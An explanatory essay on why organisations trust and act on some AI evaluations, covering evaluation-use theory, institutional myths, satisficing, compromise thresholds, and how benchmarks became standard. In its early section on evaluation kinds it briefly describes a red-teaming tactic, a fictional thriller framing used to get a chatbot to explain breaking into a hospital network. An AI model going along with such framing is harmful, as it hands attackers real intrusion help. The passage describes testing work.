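# How Organisations Decide Which AI Evaluations to Trust and Act On

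## What it means for an AI evaluation to be accepted

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The companies that develop AI models evaluate their own products, and outside evaluators, academic researchers and government institutes also run evaluations. The results can influence whether a company releases a model, which safeguards it adds and whether a hospital or a ministry buys the product, but sometimes they affect none of these decisions. Their influence depends partly on the quality of the test and partly on the written rules, working habits and shared beliefs of the organisations that handle the results.

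Acceptance matters because other evidence about AI tends to come late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. An evaluation offers some evidence before harm occurs, but it is useful only if someone with authority believes it.

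### Kinds of evaluation, and who runs them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, scores a model's answers to questions about laboratory work on viruses. On many benchmarks, software marks the answers, and that software is often itself a large language model (LLM), an AI system that produces text. Automated marking makes it easy to repeat a benchmark on each new model. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models all score too high for it to distinguish between them.

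In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. A tester might tell a chatbot that she is writing a thriller and ask for a scene in which the villain accurately explains how to break into a hospital's network. If the chatbot complies, the developer has found a vulnerability, but a refusal shows only that this approach failed.

An A/B test is run on real users. A company might give a tenth of its customers a friendlier version of its chatbot for a fortnight, leave the rest on the old one, and compare how many in each group come back the next day. The test records how many people actually behave, but return visits are a poor guide to whether the chatbot gave sound advice.

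Trials with people are slower and more expensive than benchmarks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the other group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, so AI made no significant difference on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Yet leading models were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks at the time.

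Other results from the same trial suggest that AI may have helped. The AI group had somewhat higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range of uncertainty from 0.74 (a loss) to 2.62. People who worry about AI and biological weapons and people who don't can therefore both quote the study accurately, but not as a measurement of the models of late 2026, because the participants used models from summer 2025.

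Hong and most of the team work at Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, while one of the two senior authors works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Outside evaluators like these have no product to sell, but they often have less money and access than the developer's own staff. Governments have also built their own testing bodies. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published a guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). According to the guide, evaluators should first decide why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and check that the test measures it (construct validity). They should then choose the benchmarks, design the procedure, run it and look for errors.

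The guide covers only automatically marked tests. It leaves red teaming, trials with people, and propensity evaluations, which estimate how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, to other documents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also excludes the interpretation of results. That is a reasonable limit for a technical manual, but an evaluator could follow every step without knowing whether anyone will act on the results.

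### Four senses of acceptance

An AI evaluation can be accepted in four senses. People may believe its result. They may use it in a decision, choosing differently than they would have without it. A rule may make it binding, whatever anyone thinks of it. Or outsiders such as customers, journalists and courts may treat it as proof that a product is safe or that the company behind it is competent. In the strict sense, an evaluation is accepted when people with authority believe its result and let it affect what they do, even if no rule makes it binding and no outsiders treat it as proof.

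An invented case shows that believing an evaluation result and acting on it are separate. A developer's security staff test a new model on 100 hacking tasks, and it completes 60. The staff and the executives believe the result, but the executives don't act on it. They release the model on the planned date because a rival is about to launch. The next year, a government forbids its agencies to buy any model that completes more than 50 of the tasks. By then the security staff have learned that newer models saw many of the answers during training. They no longer trust the score, but it still determines whether the developer can sell a model to the government. A product manager who shares their doubts still uses the scores to choose between two draft models, because the meeting has no other number to go on. Finally, one model scores 40. A headteacher sees the figure in a brochure and takes it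 as proof that the chatbot is safe for children, although the hacking tasks have no bearing on that.

Researchers drew much the same distinctions in the 1960s and 1970s, when the US government paid for many evaluations of its social programmes and officials did not use many of the reports. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) traces three categories from this period. In instrumental use, findings shape a specific decision. In conceptual use, they influence how officials think, without any action that one could document. In symbolic use, officials cite findings to justify a position they hold on other grounds, or announce an evaluation to appear active while they postpone action. *The Uses of Research in Policy and Practice* (Tseng, 2012) adds imposed use, where a government ties funding to programmes with evidence behind them.

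The match with the four senses of acceptance is close but not exact. Conceptual use covers more than believing a single result. Symbolic use is an attempt by an organisation, but the audience decides whether to treat a result as proof.

Outsiders can't easily tell these uses apart. Alkin and King describe a test that Pelz proposed in 1978. If evidence persuades an official to choose option A over option B, the use is instrumental. If the official had already chosen B and the evidence strengthens that belief, the use is conceptual, and if it helps the official defend B in front of a committee, the use is symbolic. The same report could serve all three purposes. So when a company announces that an evaluation "informed" a release, readers learn little from the statement unless they know what the company would have done with the opposite result.

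Results can also go unused for years for understandable reasons. D.A.R.E., a programme that sent police officers into classrooms to warn children about drugs, ran in 60 to 80% of American school districts. Districts kept it even after evaluations began to show that its pupils were no less likely than others to use drugs as teenagers. Carol Weiss, a Harvard researcher who studied how governments use evidence, interviewed the people who chose drug programmes in 16 districts, all in states where randomised trials had found no effect. According to the class notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, some of them had never expected an hour a week to change what teenagers did five years later. They valued the programme because pupils got to know a police officer. Others trusted what they had seen in their own schools more than they trusted the trials.

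By the time of the interviews, about eight years after the first negative evidence, many of the districts had cut the programme back or dropped it, partly because teenage drug use no longer felt like a crisis. The trials probably had some effect too, but they measured an outcome that some of the districts did not much care about, a problem that better statistics would not have fixed.

### Policies, culture and myths

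Three things influence what happens to an evaluation result. The most visible is policy, meaning written rules. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced models to evaluate them, and a code of practice gives the details. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists benchmarks, red teaming and trials with people among the methods that companies can use. Companies also write their own policies, mainly safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

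A rule that requires a company to run a test is weaker than one that requires it to act on the result. The European code is meant to impose both requirements. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares the safety practices of AI companies, highlights a measure requiring companies that sign the code to base their go/no-go decisions on whether the risks are "deemed acceptable". Another measure requires them to assign and document responsibility for those risks at every level of the organisation. Someone must still judge whether the risks are acceptable, and no written rule fully determines how.

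Some rules are never written down because they are built into how something is measured. Jacobs (2021), in *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, gives the example of a hiring tool that scores "employee quality" by past salary. Choosing that measure looks like a technical detail, but it is in effect a policy that carries existing pay gaps between men and women into future hiring.

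Culture here means the habits and incentives that determine whose claims people accept. Tseng reports that people judge research by their professional training, by what they already know and by whether they can act on it. Tseng also reports that administrators with a question turn first to trusted peers in similar jobs. In one project Tseng describes, researchers observed about 250 school board meetings in Wisconsin. Speakers cited examples most often, then experience. Research came fifth among six kinds of evidence, ahead only of law and policy. The ranking may well differ at AI companies, which employ far more trained researchers than school boards do. But a safety team may still need to persuade an executive whose bonus depends on the launch date to accept its finding.

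The last influence is the institutional myth, a widely shared belief that a practice is rational and proper. This belief leads organisations to adopt the practice whether or not it works for them. The idea comes from the Stanford sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan.

### Meyer and Rowan's argument

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) cited field research showing that staff often broke the rules, managers often failed to carry out decisions, and inspection was frequently too vague to coordinate anything. These findings fitted badly with the usual explanation for why organisations had so many departments, procedures and policies, which was that formal structure made complex work efficient by coordinating it. If formal procedures do so little to organise the work, something else must explain why they spread.

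Their answer was legitimacy. Lawmakers, courts, professions and the public come to regard certain practices as the rational way to run an organisation. Meyer and Rowan call such a belief a myth when it turns a social aim into a technical matter with a correct procedure, and is so well established that no single organisation can easily opt out. People then take the procedure for granted without checking what it achieves. Adopting it makes an organisation look responsible and helps it attract money and support, while an organisation without it risks a charge of negligence even if its work is good.

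One of their examples is the economic forecast. A company gains by employing economists even though "no one may read, understand, or believe" their analyses, because the analyses reassure investors beforehand and, if the plan fails, let managers show that they decided by rational means. An AI safety evaluation could serve both purposes for a company. In *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to American evaluators, Weiss similarly argued that officials who commission and cite studies show colleagues and the public that they are good decision makers, because this is what good decision makers do.

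A practice adopted for its appearance may fit the actual work badly, and close inspection would reveal this. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected organisations to let daily practice diverge from formal structure (decoupling), to rely on everyone's good faith, and to keep inspection and evaluation to a minimum or make them ceremonial. An AI evaluation can expose a gap between what a company promises and what its model does, but it can also be ceremonial itself.

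A "myth" in Meyer and Rowan's sense need not be false. They noted that a particularly effective practice can become a myth once laws and professional training spread it. They called the confidence that ceremony generates "in no way fraudulent", because committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things work, and they took no position on whether such organisations do better or worse overall. The idea that a responsible developer tests its models before release is a myth in this sense, and it is very probably good advice too.

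Their paper makes a theoretical argument, illustrated with examples from schools, hospitals and businesses, and ends with hypotheses for others to test. By its own logic, the argument should apply best where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. A school leaver's education is much harder to inspect than a car, and the safety of an AI model seems more like the education. People also want a substitute for inspection. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay on AI oversight in Issues in Science and Technology, describes regulators who want definite thresholds, a public that wants clear judgements and buyers who want comparable ratings. A single score suits all of them, even when the model has improved in one respect and got worse in another.

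### The order of tasks

Policies, culture and myths affect every stage of an evaluation. Somebody chooses the test, often one that rival developers already report. This is a small instance of isomorphism, the tendency of organisations in one field to become alike. Somebody also chooses the tester, who may work for the developer, an outside group or a government. The developer or a regulator sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards or a new decision. After the test, people have to agree on what the score means. Executives then decide whether to release the model, often with other evidence that conflicts with the result, and they may well settle for the first option that is good enough (satisficing). At release, the developer reports its tests in a document known as a system card. Governments decide for themselves whether to rely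 on the result. Finally, somebody has to check whether the developer did what the result called for. These stages do not always happen in this order. A developer may, for instance, revise a threshold after a model has reached it.

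## Why organisations settle for compromises

Several groups usually have a say in how a company evaluates an AI model, and they rarely want the same thing. For example, the safety team may want more time for testing when the product team has already promised customers a release date. The groups tend to settle on an option they can all accept, even though it may be no group's first choice. Researchers have studied this kind of compromise since the 1930s, mostly in city governments, businesses, universities and hospitals. They disagree about what causes it and whether it is a fault.

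### Good enough

*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, the economist Herbert Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), describes his field study in 1934 and 1935 of Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran together. Their heads appeared to agree on the aims of the programme and weren't competing for control, but they argued constantly about how to split the money between maintenance and play supervision. Economics textbooks recommended moving money from one activity to the other until an extra dollar did equal good in both. Neither manager could do this, because nobody could measure how much good a mended fence did compared with an hour of supervision. The public works manager also thought of a playground as a patch of green in a grey city, while the recreation manager thought of it as a place for children to play with adults on hand.

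An AI company has much the same trouble when it weighs the harmless questions its chatbot refuses against the harmful ones it answers.

Textbook rational choice, as Simon summarised it, requires a person to know every option, work out what would follow from each, and compare all the results on one consistent scale. People can't do this for most decisions that matter. They try to choose sensibly with limited knowledge and ability to calculate, which Simon called bounded rationality. They start with an aspiration level, a rough idea of how good an option needs to be, and take the first option they find that reaches it. This is known as satisficing. People raise their aspirations when good options are easy to find and lower them when good options are scarce.

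Suppose a team needs a test of how persuasive a model is. It wants one that takes less than a week to run and that outsiders will recognise. The third test it looks at meets both conditions, so nobody looks at the fourth, which might have been much better. If the first ten tests had all failed, the team would probably have accepted one that takes two weeks.

People also make hard problems manageable by replacing a vague goal with one they can measure, and by dividing the work among specialists. Both methods help, but they also cause disagreement, because specialists come to see the whole problem through their own part of it. A 1958 study by Dearborn and Simon compared how executives read the same business case. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organisation.

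Many economists were unimpressed. Milton Friedman argued that a theory needs only to predict well enough for the purpose in hand, however unrealistic its assumptions. Simon replied that such economists believed businessmen maximised but were happy to satisfice when judging their own theories. George Stigler's objection was harder to answer. Searching takes time and money, so someone buying a second-hand car makes the best choice by stopping when another visit to a dealer isn't worth the trouble. Simon answered that the buyer would have to know how much time and money further searching would take and what it would gain, which is often harder to work out than the original decision. He conceded that people who adjust their aspirations with experience might, in the long run, make the same choices as they would by full calculation.

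The evidence for satisficing came mainly from field studies inside companies, and Simon admitted that there were too few of them. An AI company can, in some respects, search with far less effort than a 1950s firm could, since it can run thousands of test questions overnight. But easier searching helps little with the Milwaukee problem, where the managers lacked a common scale of value.

### Conflicting goals, one at a time

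In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Simon's colleagues Richard Cyert and James March applied these ideas to whole companies, which they described as coalitions of groups with conflicting goals. The sales department wants plenty of stock so that it never disappoints a customer, while finance wants little because stock ties up money. Each goal is set as an acceptable level. When one falls below its level, managers look for a remedy close to the symptom and move on once the complaints stop. They do the same when another goal falls short, without working out how much of one goal is worth how much of another.

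Cyert and March called settling for a compromise the "quasi-resolution" of conflict, because the conflict remains. Companies can tolerate it while they have slack, meaning more money, staff and time than they need.

A chatbot company's customers might complain in March that the chatbot won't discuss medicines, leading the product team to loosen a filter. In May a newspaper prints a dangerous answer the chatbot gave about painkillers, and the safety team tightens the filter again. Each team has done its job and met an acceptable level for a few weeks, but nobody has asked how many patients the chatbot should refuse to prevent one dangerous answer. A company racing a rival has less slack, so the two goals would probably conflict sooner.

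The theory grew out of close studies of particular decisions in several companies. In 1952 the economist Edward Mason had already doubted that this kind of research improved much on the older view of a company as a single entrepreneur, at least for economic analysis. He may have been right about forecasting prices across an industry, but the older view doesn't help explain why a company loosened and tightened the same filter within three months.

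### Small steps

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, thought much of this untidiness was sensible. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, Lindblom (1961) disagreed with economists who wanted the US Congress to set clear objectives and review the federal budget as a whole. The budget document was 2,000 pages long and covered about 70 billion dollars. He doubted that any person or committee could compare everything in it, and thought a more ambitious attempt might well make the decisions worse.

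Officials mostly use what Lindblom called the incremental method. They start with the existing policy, consider a few alternatives that differ slightly from it, and analyse only the differences. They treat each choice as one in a series, expecting to adjust it later. They also discover what they value by choosing. For example, few people can say how much inflation they would accept for lower unemployment, but they can choose between two specific budgets.

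People can agree on a decision much more easily when they don't also have to agree on the reasons for it. Two legislators can vote for the same sales tax for different reasons. In an AI company, a safety researcher might back a gradual release because it would expose faults early, while a sales manager might back it because a waiting list creates demand.

Lindblom's boldest claim is that a policy as a whole can be rational even though every participant neglected something important, provided that somebody takes up whatever the others neglected. He imagined a president who plans new highways with defence, traffic and economic growth in mind, and ignores toll-road owners, the states' shares of federal money and church attendance. The states and the toll-road owners make their case when the plan reaches Congress. Years later, church leaders notice that people are out driving on Sundays and look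 for a remedy of their own. In an earlier essay, which the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* explains to students, Lindblom treated agreement itself as the sign of a good policy.

That is a large proviso, because people who don't know they are at risk don't lobby, and Lindblom allowed that a neglected value might move no one to action for a decade. His paper is also more an argument than a test, since he drew on familiar facts about Congress and called for research to document the pattern. Bendor (2015) looked back at the debate in *Incrementalism Dead yet Flourishing* and found that later evidence had strengthened Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning. Incrementalism had almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its separate techniques were thriving in many applied fields, often combined with the optimisation that Lindblom had distrusted.

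Congress is also unusually well suited to small steps because it revisits the budget every year and organised interests read the drafts. A company's release meeting may include nobody who represents the public, and the next AI model may differ from the last by much more than a small step.

### Problems that miss the meeting

Simon, Cyert and March, and Lindblom all assumed that a decision addresses the problem at hand, however roughly. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) dropped that assumption. It describes organisations where goals are unclear, people only partly understand how their work produces results, and participants come and go. A meeting there is like a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. Solutions can come before problems, as when a team buys a testing tool and then looks for something to test.

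Cohen and colleagues distinguished three ways organisations make decisions. In resolution, people work on the problem until they solve it. In oversight, they decide quickly while the problem is attached to another decision. In flight, they wait until the problem has moved to another decision, then decide without solving it.

Testers might find that a model gives dangerous advice about drug doses. If the tester who understands the finding is busy with an audit, the release meeting may approve the model before anyone mentions the problem. This is a decision by oversight. In a decision by flight, the meeting argues about the finding for two weeks, until the group planning the next model agrees to look into it. The release then goes ahead with the advice as dangerous as before. Nobody makes a bargain with the testers or overrules them in either case.

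In a computer simulation of garbage can decision-making, flight and oversight accounted for most decisions, and important decisions were less likely than unimportant ones to solve problems. According to Managing Research Library's *Garbage Can Decision Process*, this suggests how an organisation can keep making decisions without ever solving its problems.

The evidence for the garbage can model is thin, though. The podcast Talking About Organizations calls the original paper "far from an empirical study", since it used a simulation to explore an idea. Glynn, Greve and Rao (2020), in *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making*, observe that people often invoke the model but rarely study it, and that critics have dismissed it as a metaphor. They rebuilt it with problems and solutions arriving at random in queues. In their version, requiring a manager's approval made problem-solving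 more variable, but this result also comes from a model rather than from observing real organisations.

According to Levine's *In Defense of Institutions as "Garbage Cans"*, the garbage can model came from observing a university. Professors can skip meetings with little consequence. An AI company has a chief executive who can put a finding on the agenda and keep it there, so decisions by flight and oversight should be rarer, at least when the chief executive knows about the finding.

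### What happened to 356 decisions

Paul Nutt, a management researcher at Ohio State University, spent two decades studying how organisations' decisions turned out. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) draws on 356 decisions by managers in medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada, on matters such as new products, equipment, prices and reorganisations. An executive in each organisation suggested a decision. Nutt interviewed the person responsible and a second informant separately, wrote a summary, and had them correct it until it matched what they remembered. Two years after each decision first took effect, Nutt checked whether it was still in use. Half of the decisions were in full use, and from this Nutt concluded that half of all decisions fail.

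Decisions fared worse when managers seized on the first plausible idea. Of 131 decisions that started from a ready-made solution, 42% were in full use after two years, compared with 58% of the 107 in which managers set an objective and left the means open. One air-conditioning manufacturer took up an outside firm's idea for a solar heat pump and spent eight years failing to make a key part. Its chief executive never looked for another way to heat and cool houses efficiently. Developing several options was associated with a rise in the success rate from 56% to 70%, but managers did so in fewer than a fifth of their decisions.

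The way managers won support mattered even more:

| How managers put the decision into effect | Share of decisions | In full use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing an order | about 40% | 35% |
| Having experts argue for it | nearly 40% | 47% |
| Giving affected people a part in it | 18% | 73% |
| Showing that comparable organisations did better, and how to catch up | 7% | 92% |

One of the failed orders bears directly on evaluations. A company wanted its departments to adopt an information system that a subsidiary had developed. The department chosen for the trial kept using its old system, fed the new one false information, and then cited the malfunctions as evidence of a faulty design, and the company gave up. A team that resents an AI evaluation could spoil it in the same way, and the result could be mistaken for a real finding.

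Nutt measured whether decisions lasted, not whether they were good. A merger counted as a success if the companies completed it. A safety threshold that everyone obeyed for two years would also count as a success, even if it was far too lax. The decisions that lasted also got higher ratings for value, but the ratings came from people inside the same organisations. Managers also chose their own methods, and may have consulted more freely on plans that people were going to like anyway. In that case, some of the success attributed to consultation would be due to the plans' popularity.

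The study is fairly good evidence that people stick to decisions they helped make, but weaker evidence that those decisions are wise. Many of the cases were ordinary hospital or business matters, such as billing procedures or the purchase of a scanner, and few were much like a decision about an AI model whose developer is still discovering its abilities.

### Limits that tracked what industry had achieved

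Judging whether a lasting compromise is also a good one requires comparing it with the harm it was meant to prevent. Two researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, did this for limits on chemicals in workplace air. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a professional body, publishes "threshold limit values" for these chemicals. Each is a concentration that its committee believes nearly all workers can breathe day after day without harm. The committee meant the values as guidance, but US regulators twice adopted essentially the whole list as law, and West Germany, Britain, Japan and Sweden based their own lists on it.

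*But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) re-examined the studies the committee had cited. The 1976 list covered 488 chemicals, and for 225 of them the committee had relied at least partly on human experience. The researchers found 80% of the published references. They excluded any with doubtful measurements or unclear numbers of people, which left 158 groups and 70 substances. The median group size was ten or eleven people.

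Among people breathing air at or below the official limit, 17% had suffered adverse effects. For chemicals with limits meant to prevent irritation, 93 of 174 people had suffered them. The limit for butyl alcohol, a solvent, was 50 parts per million, but in a 1943 experiment 25 parts per million had irritated the eyes, noses and throats of most of the ten volunteers. Roach and Rappaport repeated the analysis with the 1986 edition and found that 14% of the people in the 72 groups at or below the limits had suffered effects.

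The 17% figure depends heavily on one group. Of the roughly 2,700 people it covers, 1,182 worked with tetryl, an explosive, and only 4% of those workers had symptoms, while 27% of the others did.

Roach and Rappaport then found that the limits matched the exposures reported in the studies much better than they matched the health effects. Exposure relative to the limit explained only 0.5% of the variation in how many people suffered effects in the 1976 data, and 17% in the 1986 data. The limits explained 26% of the variation in reported exposures in 1976 and 61% in 1986. A typical limit was within a factor of two of the average reported exposure. They concluded that the limits were "a compromise between health-based considerations and strictly practical industrial considerations", and that the compromise favoured industry.

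The finding of harm below the limits is stronger than the conclusion about motives because it comes from the committee's own sources, although many of the effects were no worse than a sore throat. The match between low limits and low exposures may have another explanation. Factories presumably take more care with very poisonous chemicals, and a committee that thought only about health would also have set low limits for them. Roach and Rappaport called the committee's exact reasons "a matter of conjecture", but they also quoted Herbert Stokinger, a former chairman, who had praised "realistic" limits that spared industry "wasteful over-engineering".

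Stokinger defended the limits, writing that in more than 40 years there had been no instance of serious health effects at or below them. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the limits kept falling. The limit for benzene had gone from 100 parts per million in 1945 to 10, and the limit for vinyl chloride from 500 to 5. Galer and colleagues (1992) were more favourable, calling the limits a valuable tool and noting that programmes to reduce exposure had been credited with a substantial fall in occupational illness. The official definition has hardly changed. ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* still refers to "nearly all workers" and says users must consult the documentation behind each limit.

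Both sides may have a point. A limit set at what well-run factories already achieve can protect people by forcing badly run ones to improve, but it doesn't show that the air is safe. An AI company that set its safety threshold at whatever its latest model scored would have the same problem. It would have less excuse, because it can generate new test data in a day, while the committee often had to rely on a handful of volunteers or one old factory survey.

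### Three teams, one threshold

Suppose a company is deciding what rate of harmful answers to tolerate when its chatbot gets risky requests. The safety team wants 0.5%, the legal team 2% and the product team 5%. They settle on 2%, mainly because it is in the middle.

The chatbot receives 1,000,000 risky requests a month. Each bad answer does 50 dollars of harm on average, and each month of delay to a new model costs the company 600,000 dollars. Releasing the model is worth it only if the harm comes to less than the cost of delay:

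1,000,000 × rate × 50 dollars = 600,000 dollars, so the break-even rate is 1.2%.

Nobody proposed 1.2%. When testers measure the next model at 1.6%, it passes, and the company releases it. Its 16,000 bad answers a month do 800,000 dollars of harm, more than the 600,000 dollars the model saves.

The middle figure is still far from the worst on offer:

| Threshold | Models it gets wrong | Largest monthly loss from the error |
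|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | holds back models between 0.5% and 1.2% | about 350,000 dollars |
| 2% | releases models between 1.2% and 2% | 400,000 dollars |
| 5% | releases models between 1.2% and 5% | 1,900,000 dollars |

A company that can't do the calculation, and doesn't know which team's figure is most accurate, limits its losses by choosing a compromise over the product team's figure. The safety team's figure would have reduced losses slightly more.

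The totals don't show who bears the losses. Delay costs the company 600,000 dollars, while much of the 800,000 dollars of harm may fall on users and third parties. All three teams work for the company, so the outsiders who may be harmed have no part in the decision. The teams could therefore agree to a release that benefits all of them but does more harm than good overall.

### When to compromise and when to calculate

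The best argument for the 2% threshold is that the teams may know things the calculation leaves out. The safety team may have read the worst transcripts, and the product team may know that most users ignore bad advice. If delay costs 600,000 dollars a month, the right threshold is 0.5% when a bad answer does 120 dollars of harm, 2% when it does 30 dollars, and 5% when it does 12. The calculation assumed 50 dollars, but if the true figure is 30, the 2% compromise is correct.

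Compromising on a threshold works only if the proposals reflect what people know. A product team whose bonuses depend on the launch would ask for 5% whatever evidence it had seen. Taking the middle figure gives some protection against bluffing, because the safety team could demand 0.1% and the result would still be 2%, whereas an average would fall. But if two of the three teams have the same reason to want a lax threshold, the middle figure will be lax.

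The product team's commitment to a threshold is also worth money. Suppose the chief executive imposes a threshold of 1.2%, and the product team argues for excluding borderline answers until a model with a true rate of 2.4% scores 1.2%. That model causes 1,200,000 dollars of harm a month, more than any model that honestly met the 2% threshold would. The sabotage Nutt describes suggests that this is plausible.

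As Lindblom pointed out, people can correct a compromise later, but only if someone measures the harm and the decision can be reversed. If the company counts the harm after a month, finds that it really is 50 dollars an answer, and withdraws the model, the mistake has cost a net 200,000 dollars. If nobody counts, the loss reaches 2,400,000 dollars in a year. Some decisions can't be reversed. A company can't recall a model once outsiders have downloaded it, and NASA couldn't call back the space shuttle Challenger after its launch in 1986. The hygienists' committee could lower its limit for benzene, but that couldn't undo the exposure of workers who had already breathed it.

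Calculation deserves more weight, then, when a mistake would be permanent or would fall on people with no say, and when somebody can estimate the harm reasonably well, which is hard to do. Simon noted that people can find the best answer for a simplified world or a satisfactory one for a more realistic world, and that neither approach is better in general. The break-even rate of 1.2% assumes a very simplified world. If one bad answer in 100,000 helped somebody do 10 million dollars of damage, the average harm would rise by 100 dollars and the break-even rate would drop to 0.4%, which is stricter than even the safety team asked for.

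The teams could at least put their disagreement in a form that evidence can settle. They can only haggle over whether to choose 0.5% or 5%, but they can look at complaints, refunds and injuries to estimate whether a bad answer does 120 dollars of harm or 12. They may still compromise on that estimate, but somebody can check it.

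## Choosing the test: how some benchmarks become standard

A chatbot's rate of harmful answers depends on which questions the testers ask, so people need to choose a test before they can sensibly debate a threshold. Few teams write their own test if they can use an established one. Comparing AI systems on shared tests became routine largely because a US defence agency wanted to know in the 1980s whether the research it funded was achieving anything.

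### A contest in speech recognition

For decades, the agency now called DARPA gave leading AI researchers large grants and asked for little in return, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), which draws on interviews, archives and publication data. Programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they paid for, and some watched researchers for nervousness and perspiration during presentations. Senior academics interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered "patient money" and small demonstrations that impressed people because no machine had done such things before.

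Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into petrol. So when the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears wanted to fund it again in 1985, he proposed a competition. DARPA would choose the task and test each team's system on recordings that no competitor had seen. The team whose system transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. This arrangement became known as the Common Task Framework or, informally, benchmarking.

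Charles Wayne, another programme manager, ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system, and the company BBN Technologies entered a statistical one, a kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical system won narrowly, then beat the rule-based one decisively the next year, when DARPA invited five more teams. The contests were scored by counting correct words, a crude measure that treated trivial and crucial words alike, but the results settled a dispute that years of argument had not. Researchers put up with the measure partly because money was scarce, though one complained that it was "like being in first grade again".

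DARPA attached grants to benchmark scores, but it didn't invent benchmarking alone. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) gives much of the credit to Fred Jelinek at IBM, which supplied data, and *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s.

Conferences then began to run their own company-sponsored contests, and a record score gradually became necessary, though not sufficient, for publishing at the main machine learning conferences. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, a contest to recognise objects in photographs, by more than ten percentage points. Research on neural networks began to grow rapidly the next year, while work on rival methods stayed flat. Power over the tests also shifted from government towards companies. In 2022 the US government spent more than 6 billion dollars on AI research,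 while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least 20 billion.

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks helped one approach crowd out the others, because large neural networks do best on accuracy and worse on qualities that benchmarks don't measure, such as being easy to explain. Their publication data clearly show the crowding out, but can't separate the effect of benchmarks from that of cheap graphics chips and huge datasets, which Koch and Peterson also credit. An earlier episode suggests that a shared test can mislead a whole field for a while. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a rival method looked stronger on late-1990s benchmarks, and researchers turned away from the neural networks that now underlie almost all of AI. The scores correctly showed which method worked better at the time, but were a poor guide to which would work better with far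 more data.

### Pressure, imitation and training

Benchmarks spread in much the same ways as other organisational habits. The sociologist Walter Powell used to see brightly dressed students change into sober business clothes in the bathrooms before job interviews, according to Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*. He and a colleague, Paul DiMaggio, wondered why organisations did something similar. In an explanation first published in 1983 and reprinted in *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000), they argue that organisations in an established field grow more alike even as each tries to change. They call this convergence isomorphism and describe three routes to it.

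Coercive isomorphism comes from pressure by organisations that control money or permission. A speech laboratory that wanted DARPA's grant had to enter DARPA's contest, even if it objected to the word-based scoring. Customers can apply the same pressure, and so can governments that write a test into their rules. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks or decided against them. They labelled four passages as cases where someone ran a benchmark because a customer asked for it.

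DiMaggio and Powell expect organisations to imitate one another, which they call mimetic isomorphism, when goals are vague and the technology is poorly understood. Both conditions hold for a claim such as "our model reasons well". One researcher told Hardy and colleagues that anyone evaluating a language model would use MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and two other well-known tests "because everyone uses them". But imitation is rarely the whole motive. The interviewers had a label for interview passages about running a test purely because it was popular, and they never used it.

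Normative isomorphism works through shared professional training. An AI team lead said that an academic paper won't get published if it "doesn't beat the benchmark." Doctoral students learn this early, and many go on to work for developers. They also learn not to spend time developing better tests. One student said that reviewers would probably reject a paper offering a new benchmark because it contained no new method.

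A developer that reports results on the same maths exam as its rivals may be meeting customers' requirements, copying competitors or doing what its staff learned at university. Its announcement will look the same in each case, but the reason matters to anyone who wants the developer to switch to a better test. A large customer can change its requirements quickly, and imitators may follow if a leading company switches first, but professional habits can take a generation of students to change.

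### What developers reported in 2025

If all three pressures are at work, developers should report much the same tests. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) checked this in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*. They read the announcements of all 139 models that 11 prominent developers, seven Western and four Chinese, released in 2025, and recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned, 231 in all.

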